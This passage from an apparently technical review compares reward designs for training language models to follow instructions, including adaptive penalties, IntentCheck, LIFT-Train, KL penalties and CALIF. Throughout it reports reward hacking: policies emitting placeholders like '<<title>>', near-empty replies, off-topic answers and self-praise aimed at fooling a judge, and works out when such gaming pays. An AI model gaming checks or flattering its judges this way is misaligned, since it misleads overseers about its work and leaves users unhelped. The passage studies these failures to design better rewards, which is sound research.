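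Before applying the gate, Yu and colleagues stretch each criterion's scores within the group so that close answers are easier to rank. If every answer is above the pass threshold, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. The gate can then reject answers with high original scores. Suppose four answers score 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 on each of two essential criteria. After stretching, the first three count as only partly meeting both criteria, so they earn nothing. The problem affects finely graded criteria, such as text similarity, more than pass-or-fail ones.

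Across 15 benchmarks for questions about images, the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than ordinary RLVR. Yu and colleagues did not test the gate separately from their other changes, so its contribution is unknown.

### Penalties that adapt to the group

A fixed gate sets the reward to zero for every violation. In *RLMR*, which trains models for creative writing, Liao, Zhang and colleagues instead calculate a new penalty for each group of answers, just large enough to give every violating answer a negative advantage. One model scores the quality of each text, and another checks whether the text meets all its constraints. This check is all-or-nothing because they consider partial compliance in creative writing "functionally equivalent to complete failure".

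Suppose a group has n texts with quality scores r₁ to rₙ, and k of the texts break a constraint. The penalty subtracted from each violating text is

δ = (n · (r_max + γ) − Σrᵢ) / (n − k)

where r_max is the highest score among the violating texts and γ is how far below the group's new mean that text must end up. In Liao and colleagues' example, three texts score 8, 8 and 3, the second breaks a constraint, and γ is 1. The penalty is (3 × 9 − 19) / 2 = 4. The scores become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5, so only the first text gets a positive advantage.

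The violating text still ranks above the third one, which met its constraints but was badly written. An equal average of quality and compliance would rank the violating text last, with 0.4 against 0.65 if quality is scored from 0 to 1. The choice of method matters more when most texts in a group break their constraints. Under averaging, the best of these can score above the group's mean, so training reinforces it. The adaptive penalty prevents this as long as at least one text complies. If none does, n − k is zero and no penalty can work, so Liao and colleagues discard the group and sample new prompts.

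The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-32B. A language model assigned the writing scores.

| Training reward | Writing score | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 74.8 | 83.4 |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 68.4 | 80.4 |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Average of both | 7.13 | 73.9 | 84.0 |
| Adaptive penalty, no filtering | 7.34 | 77.8 | 87.1 |
| Adaptive penalty with filtering | 7.93 | 79.0 | 86.7 |

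Instruction following fell under the quality-only reward, and Liao and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking. The answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, which made length limits hard to meet. Training on constraints alone lowered the writing score, even though an answer had to meet every constraint to receive any reward.

The adaptive penalty improved on averaging mainly in instruction following. Most of the full method's lead in writing quality came from discarding uninformative groups, which added 0.59 points, while the penalty added 0.21. Human raters found the full method's texts satisfactory more often than those from averaging. One weakness is that a language model, not a program, checks the word limits.

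### Soft and hard constraints in separate stages

*STAIF* keeps the two kinds of score separate by training in two stages. In the first, the model learns soft constraints through preference tuning. Each prompt is paired with one answer written to the full instruction and three worse ones, written to versions with half the soft constraints removed, all of them removed, or their meaning reversed. The second stage uses GRPO with the average of the hard checks as the reward. It has no judge, so the policy cannot gain reward by breaking a hard constraint to raise a judge's score.

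For Qwen2.5-7B, training in separate stages reached 87.0% on IFEval and 44.2% on IFBench, while applying the same two kinds of training to all constraints together reached 84.5% and 41.1%. These are single runs, and both benchmarks contain only code-checked constraints, so the comparison doesn't measure performance on soft constraints.

The share of CFBench prompts with every constraint met rose from 46% after the first stage to 51% after the second, even though the second stage's reward ignores soft constraints. For Tülu 3 8B, which started from supervised fine-tuning only, the share rose from 33% to 35%. Even without the first stage, training on hard checks raised Tülu's score from 29% to 33%. Leaving soft constraints out of the reward therefore doesn't always reduce compliance with them, although it did in the experiment by Peng and colleagues.

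The second stage uses an average, so the policy can still give up one hard constraint to meet others. *STAIF* lists a stricter, product-based reward as future work.

Another way to avoid adding scores into a single number is to rank answers only when the order is clear. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) compares complete answers with a Pareto ranking, in which one answer beats another only if it does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. If answer A does better on length and answer B does better on tone, neither beats the other. The drawback is that many pairs can't be ranked. If a policy meets each of five constraints 70% of the time, independently, about 48% of pairs have a clear winner, and with ten constraints the share falls to 18%.

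### Gaming under strict rules

A stricter scoring rule can stop a policy from trading one constraint for another, but an empty answer that passes every check still earns the full reward.

Strict scoring rules don't necessarily weaken the incentive to give near-empty replies. Suppose full replies meet each of five constraints 70% of the time and near-empty replies meet each 95% of the time, all independently, and a large group contains equal numbers of both. If the reward is the average score across constraints, the near-empty replies have an average advantage about 1.2 higher than the full ones. Under the all-or-nothing rule, 77% of the near-empty replies succeed, compared with 17% of the full ones. The gap in average reward is larger, but so is the standard deviation of the rewards, so the gap in advantage is again about 1.2.

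Two training runs described earlier show that strict rewards can be gamed: the IFTrain run by Goldstein and colleagues, in which the policy learned to answer "China", and the run by Guo and colleagues without IntentCheck. Both gave the full reward only to answers that passed every check.

Goldstein and colleagues' other run, on LIFT-Train, used a more lenient rule. The reward is a weighted sum, so success on one criterion can offset failure on another, but most of the weight goes to the required content of each section of the document. The share of short, high-scoring answers stayed at 0%, though the longer tasks probably explain part of the difference between the runs.

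## Scoring whether the request was answered

Combining the checks more strictly does not help the shop's customer if none of them concerns the late parcel. Three teams have therefore made the reward depend on the request itself. Pyatkin and colleagues add a general quality rating, Guo and colleagues ask a judge whether the answer does what the user wanted, and Goldstein and colleagues turn the required content into separate constraints. All three methods rely on a language model's assessment, so a policy may learn to exploit that model's errors.

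### A bonus from a preference model

Pyatkin and colleagues supplement the code checks with a preference model, the kind of reward model that RLVR had replaced, using the openly available one from the Tülu 3 project. It gives each answer a single score. If Vᵢ is the reward from the code checkers for answer i and Sᵢ is the preference model's score, the final reward is

Fᵢ = Vᵢ + 1 if Vᵢ > 0 and Sᵢ > 7

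Fᵢ = Vᵢ − 0.5 if Vᵢ > 0 and Sᵢ ≤ 7

Fᵢ = Vᵢ if Vᵢ ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is close to the preference model's average score over a large set of answers. The score counts only if the answer meets at least one constraint, and then it matters only whether the score is above or below 7. Scores of 8 and 12 earn the same bonus, which limits how much the policy can gain by raising the score.

Suppose the shop employee sets only the 100-word limit, and meeting it is worth 1. Four replies might score as follows.

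| Reply | Code | Preference score | Final reward | Advantage, code alone | Advantage, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, 85 words | 1 | 8 | 2 | +1.00 | +1.68 |
| Empty courtesy, 10 words | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −0.15 |
| Helpful, 130 words | 0 | 8 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.76 |
| Helpful, 140 words | 0 | 8 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.76 |

When code alone sets the reward, training reinforces the empty courtesy as strongly as the helpful short reply. With the bonus, training slightly discourages the empty courtesy, but only because the group contains a reply that is both short and helpful. If the other three replies all exceeded the limit, the rewards would be 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and the empty courtesy would get an advantage of +1.73. It would get the same advantage from code alone, because GRPO's rescaling cancels the penalty. The formula therefore doesn't discourage empty answers on difficult prompts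 where only empty answers pass.

When a prompt has several constraints, a good rating can also make up for breaking one of them. The adjustments for good and poor ratings differ by 1.5, so if each met constraint adds 1, a well-rated reply that meets two of three constraints scores 3, while a poorly rated reply that meets all three scores 2.5. Pyatkin and colleagues also allow multipliers and weights in V, which would change this balance.

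They trained the preference-tuned Tülu 3 8B with this reward for 1,100 steps.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Code checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Code checkers and preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

With the mixed reward, the model avoided most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The reward may not explain the whole difference, because this run sampled 8 answers per prompt instead of the paper's standard 16 and was probably shorter than the 2,000 steps the paper describes as typical.

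Guo and colleagues object that adding a preference model trades instruction following against general ability without removing the cause of the gaming. The scores above fit that description. Goldstein and colleagues object more specifically that a general rating doesn't separate doing the task from obeying the constraints. A fluent letter about some other order might still score above 7. The fixed threshold is also a weakness. Almost every answer to some requests may score above it, and almost no answer to others, so for those requests the bonus can't distinguish good answers from bad. AlpacaEval 2 also relies on a language model's preferences, so part of the recovered score could reflect preferences that the two models share.

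### IntentCheck

Guo and colleagues make answering the request a condition for any reward at all. Their judge returns 1 if the answer does what the user wanted and 0 otherwise, and the reward is

R = IntentCheck × hard checks × soft checks

where each factor is 0 or 1. Code supplies the hard checks, and a language model supplies the soft ones.

The judge in IntentCheck sees the instruction without its hard constraints. In the blog post example, it reads only that the user wants a title, and then the answer `<<title>>`. Nothing in this shortened instruction mentions angle brackets, so the judge has little reason to credit the placeholder. Its grading prompt sets out four checks:

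- The answer addresses the main aims of the instruction and includes every required component.
- Its reasoning has no gaps or contradictions.
- It suits the type of request. For example, it resolves a question or gives steps that someone could carry out.
- It is safe.

The prompt tells the judge to fail any answer that misses a single criterion, however good the rest is. The judge writes out its analysis and ends with yes or no.

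Suppose a group of five answers contains `<<title>>` and four real titles without brackets. The code check alone would give the placeholder an advantage of +2. With IntentCheck, all five answers score zero, so the update does not reinforce the placeholder. Pyatkin and colleagues' formula would still reinforce it, because a poorly rated answer that passes the code check scores higher than a good one that fails.

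The drawback is that more groups contain no successful answer, so the policy learns nothing from them. If a quarter of answers pass the constraint checks, about 24% of groups of five contain no success. If IntentCheck then rejects a quarter of those passing answers, the share rises to 35%.

With IntentCheck, the hack rate on trap prompts fell from 14.53% to 7.60%, but the drop is hard to interpret because Guo and colleagues don't say which run the 14.53% comes from. They found that removing the soft-constraint judge raised the hack rate only slightly. A run with that judge but without IntentCheck should therefore have had a hack rate fairly close to the 65.74% peak reached with code checkers alone, so the 14.53% may come from a different point in training or from the untrained model. The 65.74% is also the maximum over a run, whereas the 7.60% presumably describes one checkpoint.

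The model that gamed its checkers still scores higher on IFEval, at 90.0% against 83.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the full method. The gap is about as large as the six points that Pyatkin and colleagues lost by using the preference model, but not all of it is a real loss, because some of the extra passes were useless answers like `<<title>>`. The published scores don't show how many of the other extra passes were useful.

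#### How strong the judge must be

The runs below used the same judge for IntentCheck and the soft constraints. The last column is the average score on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics, reading and coding.

| Policy | Judge | IFEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None (before training) | 72.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7B | 81.9 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32B | 83.7 | 67.2 |
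| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None (before training) | 79.5 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 32B | 87.4 | 75.3 |

The 7B judge reduced the hack rate nearly as much as the 32B judge. This makes sense, since even a small model can detect that `<<title>>` is not a title. But training with the 7B judge lowered the policy's general ability by 2.3 points, while training with the 32B judge caused no loss. The smaller judge may have approved plausible answers that were wrong, or it may have made more mistakes on the soft constraints. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

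Guo and colleagues had removed mathematics, coding and logic problems from the training data because they had no correct answers to compare with. In another ablation, they left these problems in, and IFEval fell by 4.4 points and general ability by 4.8, which they attribute to incorrect training signals. Without a reference answer, a judge can easily tell that an answer attempts a calculation, but it has to do the calculation itself to know whether the result is right. IntentCheck is therefore better suited to detecting unanswered requests than wrong answers.

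The evidence that answers improved more broadly is mixed. On WildBench, a test based on real user requests, the 7B policy's score rose from 18.3 to 30.7. But the grader was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had also judged the policy's answers during training, so the policy may partly have learned that model's preferences. On FollowBench, where GPT-4o assessed the open-ended answers, the average share of prompts with every constraint met rose from 52.0% to 56.1%, but the share for content constraints fell from 57.6% to 48.8%. Judging by the scores, that category appears to have about 125 prompts, so the fall amounts to roughly 11 answers and could be due to chance. The 32B policy improved slightly in the same category.

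A yes-or-no judgment also gives no extra reward for a reply that does more than pass. If "We are sorry your parcel is late and will refund the postage" passes, a reply that also tells the customer when to expect the parcel gets the same score. The trap prompts detect only tricks against code checkers, so the measured hack rate would fall if a policy stopped copying placeholders and began to flatter its judge.

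### Content requirements in LIFT-Train

Goldstein and colleagues score more specific things than whether the answer serves the request. Most LIFT-Train prompts give a topic and an outline, and attach constraints to individual sections. One prompt is for a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships. The history section must explain the event's significance and origins, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and be in German. A judge assesses whether the section explains the significance and origins, and code checks the use of "tournament" and the language.

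The score has two parts:

R = 0.1 · (mean of structure checks) + 0.9 · (mean of all other checks)

The structure checks require the right headings and at least one paragraph in each section. The other checks each return 0 or 1 and have equal weight in the second part.

Goldstein and colleagues state that a response which satisfies the formatting constraints without useful content scores close to zero. Their formula doesn't support this. The part worth 90% also includes code-checked constraints on keywords, language, capital letters and emoji, and most of the training sets allow as many of these per section as judged ones. Suppose every section of the hockey document has two judged and two code-checked constraints, as the history section does. A document with the right headings and meaningless German filler that repeats "tournament" would score

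0.1 + 0.9 × (2/4) = 0.55

A thorough document that meets every requirement except the language one would score 0.1 + 0.9 × (3/4) ≈ 0.78. The filler still scores high, but lower than the thorough document. A reward given only when every code check passed would rank the filler higher.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged only 42.3% on the corresponding benchmark before training, so filler could still raise its reward early on. After training it averaged 82.2%, more than filler alone could score with this mixture of constraints, so the policy must have learned to satisfy the judge as well.

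The median answer length also held steady, unlike in the IFTrain run. This is better evidence that answers did not become empty than the 0% share of answers that were short but scored at least 0.8. A short answer without content could hardly reach 0.8 under this reward, so that share would stay near zero even if some answers had become empty.

#### The flat-prompt control and what still differs

LIFT-Train's prompts look very different from IFTrain's, and their outlines alone might keep answers long. As a control, Goldstein and colleagues trained on a version with flat prompts, which have no outline and apply every constraint to the whole response, as in IFEval. This version removes the structure part of the reward but keeps the judged content requirements. Goldstein and colleagues report that answers did not collapse in length here either, but give no figures.

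The topics still differ, as Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge. LIFT-Train takes its topics from Wikipedia article titles and always asks for a document, while IFTrain attaches constraints to a variety of requests, some of which deserve a short reply. The reward rules differ too, since only LIFT-Train gives partial credit.

A cleaner test would train twice on the same LIFT-Train prompts, with the judged content requirements removed from the reward in one run. If answers shrank only in that run, those requirements would be the likely reason. Goldstein and colleagues report no such run, so the task of writing a document could still account for much of the difference.

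#### What the judge sees and misses

The judge, Gemma-4-31B, scores one section against one criterion at a time on a scale from 1 to 5, and 4 or more is a pass. Goldstein and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 305 examples and found a macro-F1 of 0.73, the average of its F1 scores for acceptable and unacceptable text. The judge accepted 221 of the 227 examples that people accepted, but also 45 of the 78 that people rejected.

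The judge did better when it received only the relevant section. When it received the whole document and the full list of constraints, it wrongly accepted 68 of the 78 bad examples. Other judges were stricter. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly accepted only 29, but it also rejected 96 of the 227 good examples, which would have discouraged many good answers.

A policy can exploit this leniency by mentioning each required subject without explaining it. It could also get the facts wrong, since a document can meet the requirement to discuss the championships' origins while giving incorrect dates. Nearly all of these requirements specify content the text must include, much like the lists that led Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model to add material at the expense of accuracy. The stable answer lengths suggest that LIFT-Train's policy did not simply pad its documents, but they don't show whether the documents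 were accurate.

The same judge also scores the benchmark, so the large gain there may include points for text that people would reject.

### Whether the added judge undoes the benefit

One objection to all three methods is that they replace one exploitable check with another. Training a larger policy doesn't seem to avoid the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies and the same weak judge. The share of new credit that was wrong started at about the same level and rose about as much as with the 7-billion-parameter policy.

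The 7-billion-parameter policy was also tested on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians. The version trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The version trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

Policies also mislead judges without any planted bias. In *AdvancedIF*, policies added self-evaluations to their answers, such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" The researchers then added two criteria to every prompt, one against such artefacts and one against answers that break off mid-sentence. The paper reports that these criteria solved the problem in its experiments, but biases started late in Wang and colleagues' runs, which suggests that policies could still find new ways to mislead the judge in longer training.

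An advantage of these methods is that an answer now has to pass both a code checker and a judge, and a trick that works on one will often fail on the other. Self-praise might raise the judge's score, but it doesn't help the answer meet a word limit. A copied placeholder might pass the code checker without helping to answer the question.

How much this helps depends on the scoring rule and on how many empty answers the judge accepts. In the earlier example for strict rules, full replies meet each of five code-checked constraints 70% of the time, and near-empty replies meet each 95% of the time. If the judge is as lenient as Gemma-4-31B was with the human-labelled examples, it accepts 97% of full replies and 58% of near-empty ones. The table gives the average reward under each method, and how lenient the judge can be before near-empty replies score higher than full ones.

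| Method | Full replies | Near-empty replies | Full replies lead if the judge accepts fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference bonus | 4.46 | 5.12 | 14% of near-empty replies |
| IntentCheck | 0.16 | 0.45 | 21% of near-empty replies |
| LIFT-Train | 0.85 | 0.79 | 72% of near-empty replies |

The first row counts each met constraint as 1 and treats acceptance by the judge as a preference score above 7. The last row assumes that half of the non-structure checks are content requirements and that both kinds of reply follow the outline. All three rows assume that the judge's errors are independent of the code results.

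With such a lenient judge, training would still favour near-empty replies under the first two methods, because a single verdict has to outweigh the advantage those replies have on five code checks. LIFT-Train does better because content requirements make up almost half of its score.

Real judges probably reject blatantly empty answers much more often than this. Many of the bad examples that Gemma-4-31B accepted were presumably real attempts that missed part of a requirement, which are harder to recognise than `<<title>>`. The large effect of IntentCheck even with a 7B judge also suggests that judges catch most empty answers. The greater risk is a reply that mentions the parcel and apologises warmly but gives the customer no information, because it is short enough to pass the code checks easily and relevant enough to pass a cursory check by the judge.

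The two kinds of check also aren't fully independent. IntentCheck uses one model to judge both whether the request was answered and whether the soft constraints were met, so a warm tone that skews one verdict may also skew the other. If it does, the second verdict adds little protection.

None of the three teams reports how often its judge wrongly gave credit as training went on. A developer could measure this as *Rubric Dropout* does, by tracking the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge marks as unmet. The outside tests are mildly reassuring, since Pyatkin and colleagues' mixed reward kept the AlpacaEval 2 score close to its starting level and Guo and colleagues' models improved on FollowBench. But these tests could miss a weakness that their graders share with the training judge.

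The judges also add to the compute and memory that training needs. Guo and colleagues used eight GPUs to train the 7B policy and eight more to run its judge, for about 35 hours. LIFT-Train needs a separate call for every judged requirement, up to 28 per document in its densest sets. An 8-billion-parameter preference model needs less compute because it scores an answer without writing an analysis, but it still takes up memory throughout training. Yoon and colleagues cite these demands as a reason for designing CALIF, which takes its quality signal from the reference model already in memory during training.

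## Penalties for drift and bounds on likelihood

Many training runs keep the reference model in memory to compute the KL penalty, which limits how much the policy can change by penalizing it for moving away from the reference model. Stopping the run early also limits change, but more bluntly. Neither method changes what the reward measures, whereas CALIF changes it by adding a bonus for answers to which the reference model assigns high probability given the request.

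### Stopping early

A developer who stops early saves copies of the policy during training and releases one from before the end. Lambert and colleagues tested copies every 40 to 100 steps, and at all three model sizes they released a copy saved before the last one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they chose the copy with the best overall results on IFEval and a mathematics benchmark. IFEval can't detect empty answers, so a developer who relies on it may stop too late. In the IFTrain run by Goldstein and colleagues, such scores kept improving while the answers got shorter.

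A separate measure of response quality would give a better stopping point, but the developer can still choose only among the run's checkpoints. If quality falls as compliance rises, every checkpoint sacrifices some quality for compliance or some compliance for quality. Guo and colleagues therefore raise the same objection to early stopping as to the preference-model bonus.

### What the KL penalty charges for

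The penalty takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL = average of [log π(y | x, c) − log π_ref(y | x, c)]

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, x is the request, and c is the set of constraints. The average is over answers y sampled from the policy. Suppose the policy gives some answer 20% of the time and the reference model gives it 0.1% of the time. The difference in logs is log 200, or about 5.3. With β = 0.05, the penalty for each such answer is about 0.26, a noticeable share of a maximum reward of 1.

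Penalty coefficients from different teams are hard to compare. Lambert and colleagues used 0.05 for their final 8-billion-parameter model, but a passing answer earned a reward of 10, so the penalty was equivalent to a coefficient of 0.005 with a reward of 1. GRPO usually adds the penalty to the training loss separately from the advantages, which also changes its strength.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the KL penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind as of 2026, but developers often drop it when the reward comes from automatic checks. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that the penalty slows training and may not improve results. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength depends on the domain and that a weak penalty or none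 can work better for mathematics.

Ettinger and colleagues removed the penalty for Olmo 3 and state that this "does not lead to over-optimization". That claim is hard to reconcile with the lower quality ratings of the Olmo 3 checkpoints after RLVR, though the missing penalty may not be the cause. Removing the penalty may be less safe for word limits than for mathematics, where the check covers the final answer.

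### Why limiting drift doesn't remove empty answers

With a KL penalty, the best possible policy for a pass-or-fail reward has a simple form:

π*(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x, c) · exp(r / β)

Every passing reply becomes more likely by the same factor, so the mix of passing replies doesn't change. Suppose 30% of the reference model's replies to the shop employee are helpful and pass, 10% are empty and pass, and the other 60% fail. With β = 0.5, these shares become 62%, 21% and 17%, and empty replies still make up a quarter of those that pass.

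Real training doesn't reach this ideal policy, and the share of wrong answers among accepted ones can shift either way. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, wrong answers fell from about 13% of accepted answers to 2.5%. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, GRPO raised their share by 66 percentage points. The problems share the network's parameters, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and training on problems where the checker rejects it makes it less likely again.

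A one-word reply satisfies limits on length or repetition whatever the request, so it resembles the wrong answer that is accepted on every problem. This comparison is speculative, since the network had only about 100,000 parameters and its answers were two digits long. The KL penalty pulled the mix of answers back towards the starting mix, which also undid useful changes. In the case where training had almost eliminated the wrong answers, a coefficient of 0.3 restored them to their original share and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

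Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive what the penalty does guarantee. If training starts from the reference model with a pass rate of p₀, then under idealised updates

KL ≤ (1 − p₀) / β

and the probability of a bad passing answer can change by at most √(KL/2). With p₀ = 0.22 and β = 0.05, this allows a change of up to 2.8, which is no limit at all on a probability. The guarantee starts to mean something only when β exceeds 0.39. Even then it limits the size of the change and not its direction.

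In experiments on instruction following, Guo and colleagues found high hack rates when they used a KL penalty without IntentCheck, and concluded that the penalty cannot effectively prevent reward hacking. Adding the penalty to their full method, with a coefficient of 0.005, lowered the IFEval score by 1.1 points and general ability by 1.3. That coefficient is a single, fairly weak setting, so the results don't rule out that a stronger penalty would stop the hacking.

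Yoon and colleagues tried seven penalty coefficients from 0 to 0.05 on Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning. At 0.05, ten times the value that Guo and colleagues report, the quality rating returned to the untrained model's 3.98. But constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%, or about two more of the benchmark's 300 prompts. At this strength, the penalty prevented the model from learning much at all, including shortcuts.

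*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported a similar result earlier for learned reward models. The study compared the reward used in training with a "gold" reward that stood in for true quality. Runs with different penalties got about the same gold reward once they had drifted equally far from the starting model. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, though the researchers warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

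Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with gradient regularisation, which discourages policies whose reward would change sharply if their parameters changed slightly. They argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the reward. In their tests, the method beat a KL penalty on summaries and mathematics, and it kept a model from fooling a judge. Empty answers to instruction constraints may be harder to prevent this way. A one-word reply reliably passes a repetition limit, and so do many variations on it, so there may be no narrow peak to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show whether their method prevents a policy from settling where the reward is flat but wrong.

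More generally, Moya and colleagues prove that no method relying only on the training record can guarantee fewer bad answers without losing good ones. Suppose a checker accepts two replies, one helpful and one empty. If we swapped which of them counts as helpful, the checker's verdicts and the KL penalty would stay the same, and so would every update. A developer therefore needs either more information, such as human audits of some passing answers, or an assumption about what good answers look like. CALIF assumes that a good answer is one the reference model would be fairly likely to give to the request alone.

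### The term missing from IF-RLVR

Yoon and colleagues derive this idea from Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and an answer y,

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The left side is the probability of the answer given the whole prompt. On the right, p(c | y, x) is the probability that the answer meets the constraints, and p(y | x) is the probability of the answer as a reply to the request alone. The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one that maximises

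log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The reward in IF-RLVR is a proxy for the first term and omits the second. A polite note about a refund on a different order scores well on the first term, but few people would write it in reply to a request about a late parcel.

To estimate the second term, CALIF uses the judge-free measure described earlier, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens under the reference model, given the request alone:

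ℓ(y; x) = (1/|y|) · Σ log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Averaging the log-probabilities departs from Bayes' rule, which calls for their sum, but a sum would make the problem worse. A 100-token explanation at −1.5 per token totals −150, while a single word might total only −8, so maximising the sum would favour answers like "config".

### What happens when likelihood itself earns reward

Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood directly when training Qwen3-1.7B, adding 0.1 · exp(ℓ) to the reward of every answer that met at least one constraint. This reward produced the long, repetitive answers mentioned earlier. Likelihood rose as intended, but quality ended up lower than with IF-RLVR, and the share of two-token sequences in the answers that were distinct fell from 71.3% before training to 17.7%.

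Researchers had seen in ordinary text generation that highly likely text can be poor. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that language models assign high probability to repetition loops, whereas people regularly use less predictable words. The paper suggests that people write this way because they avoid stating the obvious. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers rated responses of varying likelihood. Quality rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, which the paper calls the "likelihood trap".

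Averaging log-probability over tokens makes it easy to raise the bonus with repetitive text. If a sensible 100-token answer averages −1.5 per token, adding 900 tokens of a repeated phrase at −0.05 each raises the overall average to −0.2 and the bonus from 0.022 to 0.082. When all the answers in a group pass every check, GRPO's rescaling turns even such small differences into full-sized advantages.

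### Two reference answers and three rewards

CALIF therefore rewards likelihood only within a range set separately for each prompt. Before training, the reference model writes one answer, y₀, to the full prompt and another, y₁, to the request without the constraints. CALIF scores both as replies to the request alone, which gives ℓ₀ and ℓ₁.

The lower bound, ℓ₀, shows how natural an answer the model could already give under the constraints. The upper bound, ℓ₁, shows how natural its answer is without them. Yoon and colleagues reason that meeting a constraint shouldn't require text that is more predictable than that. If r is the fraction of constraints met and ℓ is the likelihood score of a new answer, the reward is

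- r, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- r + 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and the answer meets at least one constraint
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

Sometimes ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, which leaves no range to reward. In that case, answers up to ℓ₁ receive r and the rest receive 0.

Suppose the shop employee asks for a reply of fewer than 100 words that includes the word "refund", and the bounds are −1.6 and −1.1. Four replies might score as follows.

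| Reply | Constraints met | ℓ | IF-RLVR reward | CALIF reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, 85 words, has "refund" | 2 of 2 | −1.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| "Refund parcel" | 2 of 2 | −4.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Helpful, 130 words, has "refund" | 1 of 2 | −1.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| "We are sorry" over and over, then "refund", 90 words | 2 of 2 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

The training prompts have at most five constraints of equal weight, so each is worth at least 0.2, twice the 0.1 bonus for a natural answer. A natural answer that meets four of five constraints earns 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, less than the 1.0 for an unnatural answer that meets all five. A policy therefore can't increase its reward by breaking a constraint to collect the bonus. With ten constraints, each would be worth only as much as the bonus, so a natural answer that missed one would tie with an unnatural answer that met them all.

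The upper bound has no such limit. The reply that repeats "We are sorry" meets both constraints but receives a lower reward than the one that breaks the word limit. This is deliberate, but the bound can also penalize good answers because ℓ₁ comes from a single sample. If the policy wrote exactly as the reference model does without constraints, about half of its answers would be above ℓ₁ and receive no reward.

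The near-empty reply "Refund parcel" keeps its full reward of 1.0, and in a GRPO group of these four replies it gets an advantage of +0.75. CALIF discourages such a reply only when enough of the others score higher. If it were the only reply to pass anything, CALIF would reinforce it as strongly as IF-RLVR does, while IntentCheck would give it no reward.

CALIF has the most influence on prompts that the policy has already mastered. If all eight answers in a group meet every constraint, IF-RLVR produces no update. If four of them also earn the bonus, CALIF gives those four an advantage of +1 and the others −1. GRPO's rescaling makes these advantages the same whether the bonus is 0.001 or 1, which may be why Yoon and colleagues found that quality held up at every bonus they tried between those values. However, larger bonuses reduced the gain in constraint satisfaction, as one would expect once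 the bonus is worth more than a constraint.

### What each bound contributes

The table shows results on IFBench for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning.

| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Quality (1–10) | Average log-probability | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
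| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, nearly every answer that meets a constraint earns the bonus, so the bonus no longer favours natural answers and the result looks like IF-RLVR. Without the upper bound, answers grow longer and quality falls, but much less than with the direct bonus. The bonus is a fixed amount, so an answer that has cleared the lower bound gains nothing by becoming more predictable.

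Setting the bounds from single samples seems to do little harm. When Yoon and colleagues instead estimated each bound from eight answers, quality stayed at 4.04 with a narrower range and 4.00 with a wider one, and constraint satisfaction was 28.67% and 30.67%, respectively.

### Results across models and benchmarks

Averaged over the five model configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction on IFBench by 7.7 points to 34.64%, while IF-RLVR reached 44.93%. CALIF's quality rating was 4.59, slightly above the starting level, while IF-RLVR's was 2.96. CALIF thus achieved 43% of IF-RLVR's gain in compliance without the loss of quality. On prompts where the answer passed both before and after training, quality rose by only 0.01.

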